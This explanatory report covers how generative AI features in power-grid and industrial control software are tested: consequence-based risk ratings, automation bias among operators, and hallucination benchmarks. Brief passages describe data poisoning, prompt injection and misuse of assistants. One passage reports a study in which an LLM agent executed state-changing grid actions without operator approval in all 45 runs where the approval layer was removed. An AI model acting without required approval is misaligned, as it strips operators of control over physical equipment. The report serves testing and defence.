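# How AI features in energy and industrial control software are evaluated before deployment

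## Grid and industrial control software and the AI features added to it

Electric utilities and industrial plants depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. On a power grid, OT includes the sensors and switches along the lines, the links that carry their signals, and the control-room software. Vendors now add generative AI to that software, which writes text, code or recommendations on request. Before a utility lets its staff rely on such a feature, it has to find out how often the answers are false, whether someone could corrupt or abuse the feature, and what harm could follow. There is no settled method for this. At a 2025 workshop held by Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory that tests grid equipment, many vendors acknowledged that they lacked a systematic way to evaluate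 the risks of AI tools. Huffman reported this in *TAIGR* (2025), an article on the laboratory's AI testing programme of that name.

### One fault, five systems

Suppose a storm drops a branch on a distribution line, which carries medium-voltage power from a substation to nearby streets. Within a fraction of a second, a relay in the substation, which monitors current and voltage, detects the surge and trips a circuit breaker. The relay does this without control-room software because a signal would take too long to travel to the control room and back.

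Control room staff learn of the event through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers field measurements and sends operators' commands to equipment. SCADA readings arrive every few seconds. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an INL white paper (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), gives one sample every four seconds as an example. The operator sees an alarm, an open breaker and a current of zero, but not where the branch lies.

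Utilities rely largely on the outage management system (OMS) to locate an outage. It combines the SCADA alarm, the network map, data on which smart meters have lost power, and customer calls to compute the most likely location. Ferguson's *Outage Management System for Utility Outage Detection* describes these inputs as incomplete and often conflicting. The OMS also opens the repair job and helps the dispatcher send a crew.

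The advanced distribution management system (ADMS), the software for running the distribution grid, helps the operator restore power to every customer who can be reconnected before a fault is repaired. The operator opens the switches on either side of the fault and feeds the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. Before anyone closes a switch, the ADMS checks that the neighbouring line can carry the extra load by running a power flow, which calculates the grid's voltages and line flows from its generation, load and network.

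Rooftop solar complicates that check. Panels on the section that lost power shut down and usually stay off for some minutes after power returns, so the restored load is larger than what the substation measured before the fault. A distributed energy resource management system (DERMS) tracks solar panels and batteries, and can discharge a battery to reduce the load on the neighbouring line.

Transmission operators, who run the high-voltage grid with an energy management system (EMS), would see only a small drop in demand. They would have more to do if the fault had disabled a whole substation. The EMS would then recalculate whether the grid still meets the N-1 security requirement, which is to stay within its limits after losing any single element.

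The crew clears the branch, repairs the line and reports back, and the operator closes the breaker through SCADA. In practice the five systems overlap, and vendors often sell several of them as one product. Power plants and waterworks are set up similarly, but on a single site, where controllers run the pumps, valves and turbines and operators supervise them from screens.

### Older machine learning and language models

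Machine learning was added to this software well before chatbots were. Utility Dive, a trade publication, lists load and weather forecasting, vegetation management and demand response among the tasks for which utilities already use deep learning. These models learn from past records and return either a number, such as the load expected at 6 p.m. tomorrow, or a label, such as "fault" or "no fault". Engineers can compare these outputs with what happened. For example, Stewart and colleagues point out that a grid frequency detector must treat a 0.2 Hz drop as a major event rather than noise. Engineers can check whether it does using recorded data.

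A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to generate text. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one fragment, appends it and repeats the calculation. This process does not check the text against the state of real equipment, such as a breaker. Developers therefore add retrieval, which fetches documents or records and gives them to the model along with the question. They can also build an agent, an LLM that works through a task in several steps and calls tools such as a grid simulator.

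How the output is used matters at least as much for safety. An advisory feature's output reaches equipment only if a person acts on it, while an acting feature can issue a command or change a setting itself. This division has little to do with how modern the AI is. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that analyses smart-meter data to predict failing transformers and reroutes power automatically, reportedly preventing 536 outages. As described, this is an acting feature, though its core task is prediction rather than generating text. The generative products described below are advisory.

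### Generative features on sale and in trial

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the US energy laboratory formerly named NREL, gives the clearest explanation of why control rooms might want such help. It divides an operator's work into monitoring, alarms, recognising a similar past case, simulating a response and then acting, and it places the greatest need for assistance in abnormal operation. The laboratory's research chatbot, eGridGPT, is an attempt to support that work. If operators use a feature mostly when conditions are unusual, the hardest questions they ask it will also be the ones with the fewest past examples to test it on.

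The simplest commercial features search procedures and manuals. *Schneider Electric* (2026), a case description from Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, covers an assistant inside Schneider's ADMS. When a user types a question, the assistant finds the relevant documentation or leads the user to the right screen. The user must still review any operational action. The description reports that training a new user takes two weeks, down from six to twelve, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

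On 15 July 2025, Emerson launched the Ovation Virtual Advisor, an assistant built into the plant's control system, for power and water operators. Emerson (2025) called it the first generative AI advisor integrated into an automation system. According to Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations*, the product can access live operating conditions, configuration and system history. It monitors controllers, workstations and networks, alerts staff to anomalies and guides them through a diagnosis. It also records each issue, the recommended action and the operator's response. The model runs on a server that Emerson supplies and the customer keeps on site, and users remain responsible for validating its output.

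Outage assistants summarise records that people would otherwise read themselves. Staff at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's transmission grid, read many free-text outage reports, often under time pressure. Stewart and colleagues describe CAISO's pilot of OATI Genie, an assistant that combines generative AI with older machine learning and fixed rules. It extracts keywords from the reports, matches them with SCADA, map and weather data, and presents the result in ordinary language. The summary could omit a transmission line that will be out of service tomorrow, and the operator would see no false statement to alert them to the error.

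Siemens' PSS®E program simulates transmission grids for planners, and the PSS®E Copilot answers questions about the program and writes Python scripts that run studies in it. Siemens' *Gridscale X PSS®E Copilot Product Sheet* (2026) describes a limited pilot with at most ten users per customer offering. The LLM runs in Siemens' cloud, while the scripts run on the customer's own computers. Customers must tell every user that output may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading and that someone must verify it independently before use. A bad script cannot open a breaker, but it can produce a study that wrongly shows that a line can carry more load, and a planner may act on that study months later.

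Of these AI features, switching suggestions come closest to controlling equipment, and here "AI" covers more than LLMs. At a trade conference in February 2026, Schneider demonstrated software that turns weather and wildfire predictions into switching plans for operators, according to Magazine Industry USA's *Advanced Grid Management Platforms for Extreme Weather Resilience*. Such software need not use a language model, because optimisation software can also produce switching plans.

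The firm Enline uses an LLM as the planner of an agent. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes how the agent takes in live measurements, selects which ADMS, DERMS and EMS calculations to run and in what order, and gives a recommendation to the operator, who makes the final decision. The case description reports that operators accept 70 to 85 per cent of recommendations and decide 40 to 65 per cent faster. Even if these self-reported figures are right, the acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether the recommendations are correct, because operators may accept them without checking.

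The abbreviation EMS can mislead buyers because it covers different kinds of software. The ABB "Energy Management System" that now has a generative assistant tracks energy use and emissions in mines, paper mills and other industries, and does not run a transmission grid.

### What vendors claim to have

Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* surveys the AI capabilities that vendors advertise for all five types of grid software and sorts the systems into four levels. A "traditional" system shows no evidence of AI or machine learning. For an "emerging" system, the vendor is planning or developing such capabilities. A "hybrid" system gets them by integrating outside applications or platforms, and a "native" system has them built into its core functionality.

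The levels describe where the AI sits in the product, not whether it works. A ten-year-old forecasting method and a new chatbot are in the same class if both are built in. "Native" AI might even be harder to test, because a utility may find it difficult to switch off or examine a component built into the core of the product.

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) compiled the survey from public material using two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Department of Energy's Joulix EnerGPT. INL's experts then reviewed the results, checking, among other things, whether the cited web addresses worked and whether the claimed capabilities matched the available documentation. INL did not independently test or verify the claims, and it warns that marketing material may overstate capabilities. One of the resulting tables, *SCADA (Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition) AI/ML Software Landscape*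 (2026), covers software as of 4 March 2026 and has columns for accuracy, false positives and negatives, and model risks. These are the right columns to include, but any figures in them are still only vendors' claims.

### How a utility comes to have AI

Stewart and colleagues distinguish four ways a utility can adopt AI. It can build the AI itself, buy a model, buy a tool that contains a model, or install a field device that contains one. This choice largely determines what the utility can test.

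Dairyland Power Cooperative built its own private generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it as a service to other rural cooperatives. A utility that builds its own system can inspect the documents the system retrieves, choose when to change the model, and rerun its tests at any time. A utility that buys a model and adapts it keeps control of its own data and the surrounding software, but usually knows little about the model's training data. The buyer of a finished tool such as the Ovation advisor mostly sees only the questions users enter and the answers the tool returns.

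AI features in devices are easy to overlook because the devices arrive as hardware, and a utility that counts only its chatbots will miss them. The meter manufacturer Itron is adding NVIDIA processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid, so that AI models can run at the meter. Some modern relays also have AI features that automate certain controls, according to Huffman.

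Money and staff also matter. Large utilities often have partnerships with research institutions and testbeds (environments that imitate a grid or plant, where software can be tested without affecting real service). Stewart and colleagues write that smaller utilities often lack the negotiating power to make a supplier adjust a product. Smaller utilities are therefore likely to depend most on tests done by others.

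### Acceptance tests and where they fall short

Utilities have long tested control software in two rounds before accepting it. In the factory acceptance test, usually at the vendor's premises, engineers from both sides work through a written script. For example, they set the signal from a breaker to "open", and the screen must show the breaker as open and raise the right alarm within a set time. Each step has a fixed input and an expected output, and it either passes or fails. In the site acceptance test, the engineers repeat the important steps after installation, with the real field devices and communication links. When the vendor later changes the software, the engineers rerun the steps that the change could affect.

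Testing software against a specification works because the program responds the same way each time, the specification lists the inputs that matter, and the version in service is the one that passed. Generative AI undermines all three assumptions.

LLM products commonly choose each word with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. Even with that randomness switched off, tiny differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change one word and then everything after it. Passing a test once therefore proves little. If a feature answers a question wrongly in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent, it still has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of answering correctly twenty times in a row. Running a model locally removes some causes of variation, such as a shared server or an unannounced update, but does not by itself make the model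 repeatable, although Emerson states that running its AI locally ensures "deterministic behavior". Even a model that gives identical answers to identical questions can answer differently when an operator rewords the question.

Unlike a breaker signal, which has only a few possible values, the input to an LLM feature can include anything an operator types, along with retrieved manuals, logs and notes that were not written for an LLM. No test script can list every possible input. Stewart and colleagues recommend edge-case tests, simulation in a digital twin (a detailed software replica of the grid) and gradual field trials. These tests only sample the possible inputs, so they produce an estimated error rate rather than a completed checklist.

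The feature may also change after it has passed evaluation. Siemens runs the Copilot's model in its own cloud, and its service terms provide for planned deployments and infrastructure updates there, so the model a customer uses could differ from the one it tested. Customers can also make changes themselves. Emerson lets users upload documents and tune the advisor's responses, which makes it more useful at a given plant but also makes it differ more from the product Emerson shipped.

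The older tests still apply to the software around the model. Engineers can use scripts to check that an advisory feature has no way to send a command, or that a conventional power-flow check rejects a proposal that would overload a line. How much more they must test depends on the possible harm, which is also how INL ranks uses of AI, but they look for the same failures in each case. Hallucination is a plausible output that is false or not supported by the information supplied, such as a citation of an isolation step that appears in no procedure. Data poisoning is the corruption of the data a model learns from, or of the stored documents it retrieves, so that its outputs become wrong. For example, someone could alter a line's rating in a manual, causing the assistant to recommend too high a load. Misuse occurs when an authorised user or an intruder uses a feature for a purpose or action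 it should not serve. For example, someone with a stolen login could get a maintenance assistant to explain how the plant's protection is set up.

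## How the possible harm decides how deeply a feature is tested

In consequence-based testing, a feature is tested more deeply the more harm a wrong, late or missing output could cause. A utility using this approach considers which equipment and people the feature can affect before it looks at the model. It may need only a few days of checks to approve a chatbot that writes text messages to customers, but spend months testing a much simpler program that opens breakers.

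### INL's method

Stewart and colleagues set out a method of this kind in their INL white paper of September 2025. They first split an AI system's performance into availability, accuracy and delay. Availability is the share of operating time in which the application works and can process inputs. Accuracy is its ability to produce correct outputs under varied conditions, including when measurements are poor. Delay is the time from a sensor reading to a usable output, and evaluators should consider the worst case, under heavy computing load.

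Applications differ in how well they can tolerate an outage, a wrong result or a delay. A utility that loses its fault-location tool can probably find the fault by hand, but losing the whole outage management system (OMS) may leave customers without power for longer. A wrong fault location can send a crew to dig in the wrong place. Delay is acceptable in a planning study but not in software that detects a falling power line to prevent a wildfire.

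The evaluator then pairs each use of AI with each attack on a list of possible attacks. INL takes its list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes rankings of software weaknesses. The ten entries include data poisoning, theft of the model, tampering with the output before it reaches the user, and input manipulation, which means falsifying the live data given to a model without altering the model itself. The white paper describes what each attack could lead to in each of eleven grid uses.

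This list suits older machine learning better than chatbots. The white paper presents it as a list for LLMs, but the entries come from OWASP's separate list for machine learning. It omits prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It also omits hallucination, because every entry describes an attack and a model can give a false answer without an attacker. Anyone who applies the method to a generative feature has to add both.

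The last step is to rate the consequences. INL's criteria cover the size and duration of lost load, safety (up to loss of life), damage to equipment, privacy, loss of critical data and cost (up to bankruptcy). They also include reliability statistics, reputation and how well staff can still reason about the system. The rating is a colour from green (lowest consequence) to red (highest). INL gives no formula for combining the criteria, so two evaluators could reach different colours from the same facts. The rating also leaves out likelihood, because it assumes that the attack has succeeded.

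### Ratings for using AI and for doing without it

INL gives four uses as examples. It also applies the same criteria to the risk a utility takes by not adopting AI, but rates that risk as low, moderate or high.

| Use of AI | Example of what could go wrong | Rating if the AI fails or is attacked | Rating for not adopting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | False temperature or vibration readings lead staff to miss a repair | Lowest (green) | Low |
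| Model validation and the shared data store | Mislabelled data lead engineers to accept a faulty model | Moderate (yellow) | No example given |
| Fault location | Injected noise hides the true location and delays restoration | Moderate to high (orange) | High (for "fault detection") |
| Autonomous grid control | False frequency data cause the system to split the grid needlessly | Highest (red) | Moderate |

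Outage management is also among the examples of non-adoption, with a moderate rating. Stewart and colleagues argue that managing outages without AI can prolong them, raise costs and erode public trust.

The two ratings are more useful together than separately. Fault detection has a high cost of non-adoption and a fairly high cost of failure, so it justifies a large testing effort. Autonomous control has the highest cost of failure but only a moderate cost of non-adoption, so utilities have less reason to adopt it quickly. The non-adoption ratings are probably somewhat too high, because INL mostly compares AI with manual work, while many utilities already have conventional software for these tasks.

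INL warns that severity depends on the model, the installation, the operations that rely on it and the organisation, so a use with moderate severity in one system may have high severity in another. The full table also needs careful reading, since its row for cybersecurity operations describes falsified thermostat data, which evidently belongs under customer load management.

### One model, three uses

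The warning about installation matters particularly for LLMs because a vendor can connect the same model to more and more of the control system. The three uses below are set in the earlier example of the storm-damaged distribution line, when a crew is on its way and the operator wants to restore the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. INL has not rated these uses, so the colours come only from applying its criteria.

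Suppose the model drafts a summary of the outage for the next shift. If the model is unavailable or slow, the dispatcher writes the summary instead. A wrong summary could misstate the cause or omit a crew, but it cannot move a switch, and workers have separate procedures to confirm that a line is dead before they touch it. This is a green use, or yellow if the summary could reveal customers' details. Engineers can test the model on past outages that have full records and count the false statements and important omissions.

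Next, the model proposes a switching order, a numbered list of switches to open and close. A wrong order could overload the neighbouring line and cut off customers who still had power, or energise the section where the crew is working. Delay now matters too, since an order based on ten-minute-old switch positions may no longer be safe. The rating rises to about orange. Besides the earlier tests, engineers need to simulate each proposed order and run a power flow calculation after every step, because an order that ends safely may still push the grid past its limits partway through. They should also give the model outdated and contradictory switch positions to see whether it declines to answer.

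Finally, the model executes the order. The order's text may be identical to the proposal, but the rating is now red because nobody can catch an error before it reaches the switch. Availability also affects safety now, since a failure partway through leaves the switching unfinished. Engineers must interrupt the connection at each step and check that independent safeguards block dangerous commands. They also need to run hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real devices exchange signals with a simulated grid, and to test INL's engineering controls, such as a manual override.

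The number of test cases also grows with the possible harm. If a feature passes *n* independent, representative cases without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one summary in 20 has a serious error, they need 59 summaries with no serious errors. To show that fewer than one switching order in 1,000 is dangerous, they need about 3,000 orders, all of them safe. A utility would have to choose its own limits, but a demonstration with a few dozen examples cannot support a red use.

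### The argument from operator approval

An operator approves every action in the switching proposal, but this stops bad advice only if the operator notices the error, has time to check it, has an independent source to check it against, and can refuse. Unless all of these conditions hold, the operator's approval doesn't justify testing the proposal almost as lightly as the summary.

INL's white paper lists over-reliance on AI among the possible risks in fault location, outage management and power-flow studies. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Electric Grid Operations* (Stolworthy, 2026), by one of the white paper's co-authors, includes "human-automation challenges" among the ways AI can cause harm on the grid.

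Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Operator approval can at best prevent errors of commission, because the operator has nothing to refuse if the feature fails to mention an overloaded line.

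No published trial appears to have given grid operators wrong AI advice and measured how often they approved it. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such advice comes from medicine, and some comes from simulated industrial plants.

#### Noticing the error

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

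These figures do not apply to a control room, because the AI was simulated and few utilities would accept a product that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But they show that experts can miss errors in their own field that, judging by their usual accuracy, they could have caught.

Small errors are harder to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, researchers planted wrong ratings among correct ones. Experts detected 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four. In a switching order, even a small error may have a large effect on the grid, because one wrong digit in a switch number could energise the wrong section.

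LLMs might make this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that their fluent explanations make advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Adding explanations does not reliably fix the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

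#### Time to check

How much time operators have to check an AI recommendation depends on the job. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes congestion management, in which a dispatcher keeps power flows within the lines' limits. The dispatcher monitors the grid at five-minute resolution and ideally acts a few hours ahead, which leaves time to question a recommendation or look for another action. Restoring power after a storm leaves less time. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) produces recommendations in under three seconds, but the operator still needs as long as before to check one.

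The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology.

In a more directly relevant control-room trial, reported in *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups with different kinds of support. Two groups had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and one of these also had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the recovery steps. The comparison between these two groups covers 21 people in each.

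In two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms. The group with AI acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any outcome measure. With only 21 participants per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, operators most need help during an alarm flood, when they also have the least time to check it. The trial compared AI support with no AI support, so it cannot show whether participants would have caught wrong advice.

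#### An independent source

Checking helps only if the second source does not contain the same mistake. If SCADA wrongly shows a switch as open, the AI feature and the operator's own power flow calculation both use the wrong switch position, and their results may agree. Calling the crew would be a better check.

Operators may also consult other sources less when they have AI support. In the pressure scenario, Amazu and colleagues found that the group with AI opened fewer procedures. This was partly the purpose of the system, which showed a shortened procedure adapted to the situation. But if that version had left out a step, fewer people would have had the full text open.

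Good design can make checking easier. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an LLM assistant for a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. A software layer between the model and the operator ensures that every number in an answer comes from a database or a grid calculation, so the operator can trace it. When they removed the layer, calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2 per cent of answers.

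#### Being able to refuse

The same layer requires the operator to approve any action that would change something before it is carried out. Each approval can be used only once and applies only to that exact action and its settings. Mylonas and colleagues tested four LLMs, and in 1,416 runs no such action went ahead without approval. Without the layer, the main model carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval. A utility should therefore test whether the layer blocks unapproved actions when the model attempts them.

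Operators also need alternatives to a recommendation they refuse. An operator who receives only one switching order can refuse it, but then has to write another while customers wait. GridOptions, a congestion tool described in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), offers operators several plans and leaves the choice to them.

Requiring a second person's approval may not help much. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

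### When review catches errors

Control-room operators differ from many of the people in these experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since its participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

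A utility can also arrange conditions that improve review. *Check the box!* reports that flight-simulator participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for overall performance or accuracy. Others did better after learning about the bias and being encouraged to verify the system.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that, in a mine-detection task, people who knew the aid's false-alarm rate kept a steady threshold for reporting a mine, while those who did not know it shifted theirs when the aid's threshold changed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they saw the advice also reduced over-reliance.

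*Black Box Warning* cites a study from medical practice with a less extreme result than the mammogram experiment. Clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Human review evidently stopped many of the errors, but a quarter would be far too many to let through in switching orders.

Good advice can also help operators make fewer mistakes. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 participants on the same simulated plant and reported lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with AI support. They also cite a nuclear-plant study in which a decision-support system reduced errors by 25 per cent among 32 graduate students. These results are a reason to develop such features, but they do not show what happens when the advice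 is wrong.

Human approval is therefore a sound reason to test a feature less in some control rooms but not in others. A planner with an hour to spare, a separate power-flow program and several options may catch nearly every error, but the same person may catch few during an alarm flood. A utility can reasonably test a feature that advises less than one that acts, but only after measuring how many errors the approval step catches.

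### Testing the operator and the feature together

If *e* is the share of the feature's proposals that are wrong, and *d* is the share of those wrong proposals that operators catch, then the share of all proposals that are wrong and still approved is *e* × (1 − *d*). For example, if 5 per cent of proposed switching orders are wrong and operators catch 80 per cent of them, 1 per cent of all proposed orders are wrong and approved. If only 0.5 per cent of the orders operators issue without the feature are wrong, the feature has made switching less safe despite the review.

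Engineers can measure *e* by testing the feature alone, but they need to test with people to measure *d*. They also cannot safely predict how well people and the feature will perform together from how well each performs alone. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but again physicians with AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

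The operators who will work with the feature should take part in the test, ideally at a control-room simulator. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has one built to utility standards, and AZoM reports that the laboratory wants to bring in grid operators to try AI tools.

Operators should first work without the feature to establish a baseline, because their own errors can be frequent. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25 per cent, and individual rates ranged from 2.33 to 6.98 per cent. With that much variation, evaluators would learn little from testing one or two operators.

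The feature's natural errors may be too rare to measure *d*. At an error rate of 2 per cent, 200 proposals would contain only about four wrong ones, so engineers have to plant errors of different kinds, such as a wrong switch, an outdated line rating or a missing crew. The order of the trials also matters, because a test that starts with obvious errors would put operators on guard and make *d* look too high. In the command-and-control experiment in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, participants completed 50 trials without support, then 50 with advice that was always correct, and then 200 with advice that was correct 80 per cent of the time. The always-correct block lets participants develop the trust that weeks of good advice would create in service.

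*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure than an acceptance rate like Enline's. The measure is how often operators abandon a correct decision after seeing wrong advice. To measure this, operators must record their own decision before they see the proposal. That step may itself improve their judgement, so the result applies to normal work only if the utility keeps the step in daily use.

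Engineers should also record both what operators think of each proposal and what they do about it. In *EduPanel*, experts agreed much less with planted errors than with correct outputs, yet they revised their ratings about as often in both cases (21 and 17 per cent). Engineers should also count good advice that operators reject and problems that neither the feature nor the operator mentions, because otherwise an operator who refuses every proposal would get a perfect score.

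To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch more than 90 per cent of a given kind of error, a test needs at least 29 planted errors, and the operators must catch all of them. If they miss one, the test needs more cases. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and 29 errors shown to the same operator are not.

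## Hallucination and how it is measured

A hallucinated output can be false or merely unsupported. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) uses "factual hallucination" for output that contradicts verifiable facts, and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text or its own logic. An answer can have one fault without the other. For example, if an assistant names the right isolation switch but the supplied procedure never mentions it, the answer is true but unsupported, and the next unsupported answer may be false.

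*HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small models that check answers against documents, divides unsupported claims into those that contradict the document and those that can't be verified from it. A reviewer can catch a contradiction by finding one passage, but has to search the whole document to confirm that information is missing.

### One wrong answer, several causes

Suppose an operator asks an assistant how much more power a line can carry. The line is rated at 100 MW and carries 60 MW, so the right answer is 40 MW, but the assistant answers 60 MW. If the supplied documents give no rating and the assistant made up a figure of 120 MW, it hallucinated. If it read both figures correctly but subtracted wrongly, it made a calculation error. If it correctly read a rating of 120 MW in the manual, but the utility withdrew that rating last year, the error comes from the outdated manual.

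The answer is false in all three cases, so a strict reader could call all of them hallucinations. Engineers distinguish them because each needs a different fix. If the feature invented a rating, they would change the feature to prevent that. If it made an arithmetic error, they would have a calculator do the arithmetic. If the manual was wrong, they would correct the manual, since a better language model would not fix that error. Because the answer is identical each time, the test has to record which passages the model received and which calculations it ran.

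If the documents contain no rating, the assistant should say so and not offer a figure. This response, called abstention, is correct here and is an error only when the documents contain the rating.

Published benchmarks define hallucination differently. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on power dispatch, using six main measures and 24 finer ones. It counted only wholly fictional concepts or technologies as hallucinations, and scored misinformation and mathematical errors separately. Under this definition, an invented rating for a real power line might not count as a hallucination. Utilities therefore can't compare two products' hallucination rates without knowing how each rate was defined.

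ElecBench also relied heavily on GPT-4, which helped write its questions. *GAIA* (2024) used the benchmark to evaluate its dispatch model, with GPT-4 scoring the answers. GPT-4 came out slightly ahead of the paper's largest model. That ranking may be right, but it depends on GPT-4's scoring of its own answers.

### Grading an N-1 check

Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, are the only connection between a power station and a town. Each is rated at 100 MW and carries 60 MW. An operator asks whether the connection meets the N-1 requirement, and the assistant replies that everything is within limits because both lines are running at 60 per cent of their rating, with a comfortable margin.

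Every number in that reply is correct, but the conclusion is false. If line A trips, the town still draws 120 MW, all of it through line B, and that exceeds the line's rating by 20 per cent. The connection is secure only while the total load stays at or below 100 MW, the rating of each line.

In a larger grid, power would spread over many paths according to their electrical properties, so the grader needs a power flow calculation. Grading software removes one element at a time, reruns the calculation, and lists every line above its rating. In this example, the list has two entries: line B at 120 MW after the loss of A, and line A at 120 MW after the loss of B. The software or a human grader then compares the assistant's answer with the list.

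| Answer | Numbers | Overloads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both lines carry 60 MW, so all is within limits" | Correct | Misses both | Wrong |
| "Losing either line puts 120 MW on the other, above its 100 MW rating" | Correct | Finds both | Correct |
| "Losing A overloads B, but losing B is safe" | None given | Misses one | Wrong |
| "Losing either line puts 110 MW on the other, above its rating" | 8 per cent too low | Finds both | Wrong if the test also grades the figure |
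| "I cannot tell without the ratings" | None given | Names none | Wrong here, correct if the question had left out the ratings |

The false reply in the top row shows why graders shouldn't check only the numbers. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, defines a faithfulness score as the share of numbers in a report that match the solver's values within a set tolerance, such as 1 per cent for line flows. The false reply would get a perfect score because both its 60 MW figures match. The tutorial pairs this score with separate checks on physical limits and the solver's status. The most damaging status error, according to the tutorial, is reporting an optimal result when the calculation never reached a solution.

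The two kinds of wrong conclusion also have different consequences. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false "safe" report leaves the grid exposed to a problem that nobody is investigating. Some benchmarks for agents penalise false "safe" reports separately, including the one in *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026).

### PS-HalluBench

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) believe their *PS-HalluBench* is the first benchmark devoted to hallucination in power systems. They wrote its 200 questions by hand, 40 in each of five categories, partly to avoid the biases of model-written questions.

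Numerical questions require a model to compute an electrical quantity or make an optimal choice, such as where to connect a generator. Topology questions are about what connects to what, such as listing the neighbours of one bus, a point where lines, generators and loads meet. Constraint verification questions require the model to find every breach of a limit on voltage, line loading or generators' reactive power, sometimes after the loss of an element. The N-1 example above is one of these.

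The other two categories test whether a model detects a faulty question. One false-premise question describes a 10-bus network that has lost a line, adds that an unreliable report suggests bus 7 is cut off, and asks how much temporary generation bus 7 needs. The model has to check whether bus 7 is cut off. One abstention question gives only the voltage magnitudes at the two ends of a lossless line and asks which way the active power flows. The direction depends on the phase angles of the voltages, so there is no basis for answering that power flows from the higher voltage to the lower.

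Two of the researchers independently prepared each reference answer and then cross-checked their results, using solvers for the numerical and constraint questions. Numerical answers had to be within 2 per cent of the reference, and choices of generator site had to match it exactly. The whole answer to a constraint question was marked wrong if it missed a breach, reported a false one, or gave the wrong component or type of breach.

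Ten models answered every question once, without tools, retrieval or code. The researchers did not encourage them to abstain or to challenge a premise. When shorter length limits cut answers off, the researchers raised the limit to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) so that truncated answers would not count as failures. Two researchers each graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 97.85 per cent and settled the other 43 by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 out of 1.

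The main measure is strict correctness. For a category with *N* questions it is

*A* = (1 / 10*N*) × Σ *y*(*m*, *q*)

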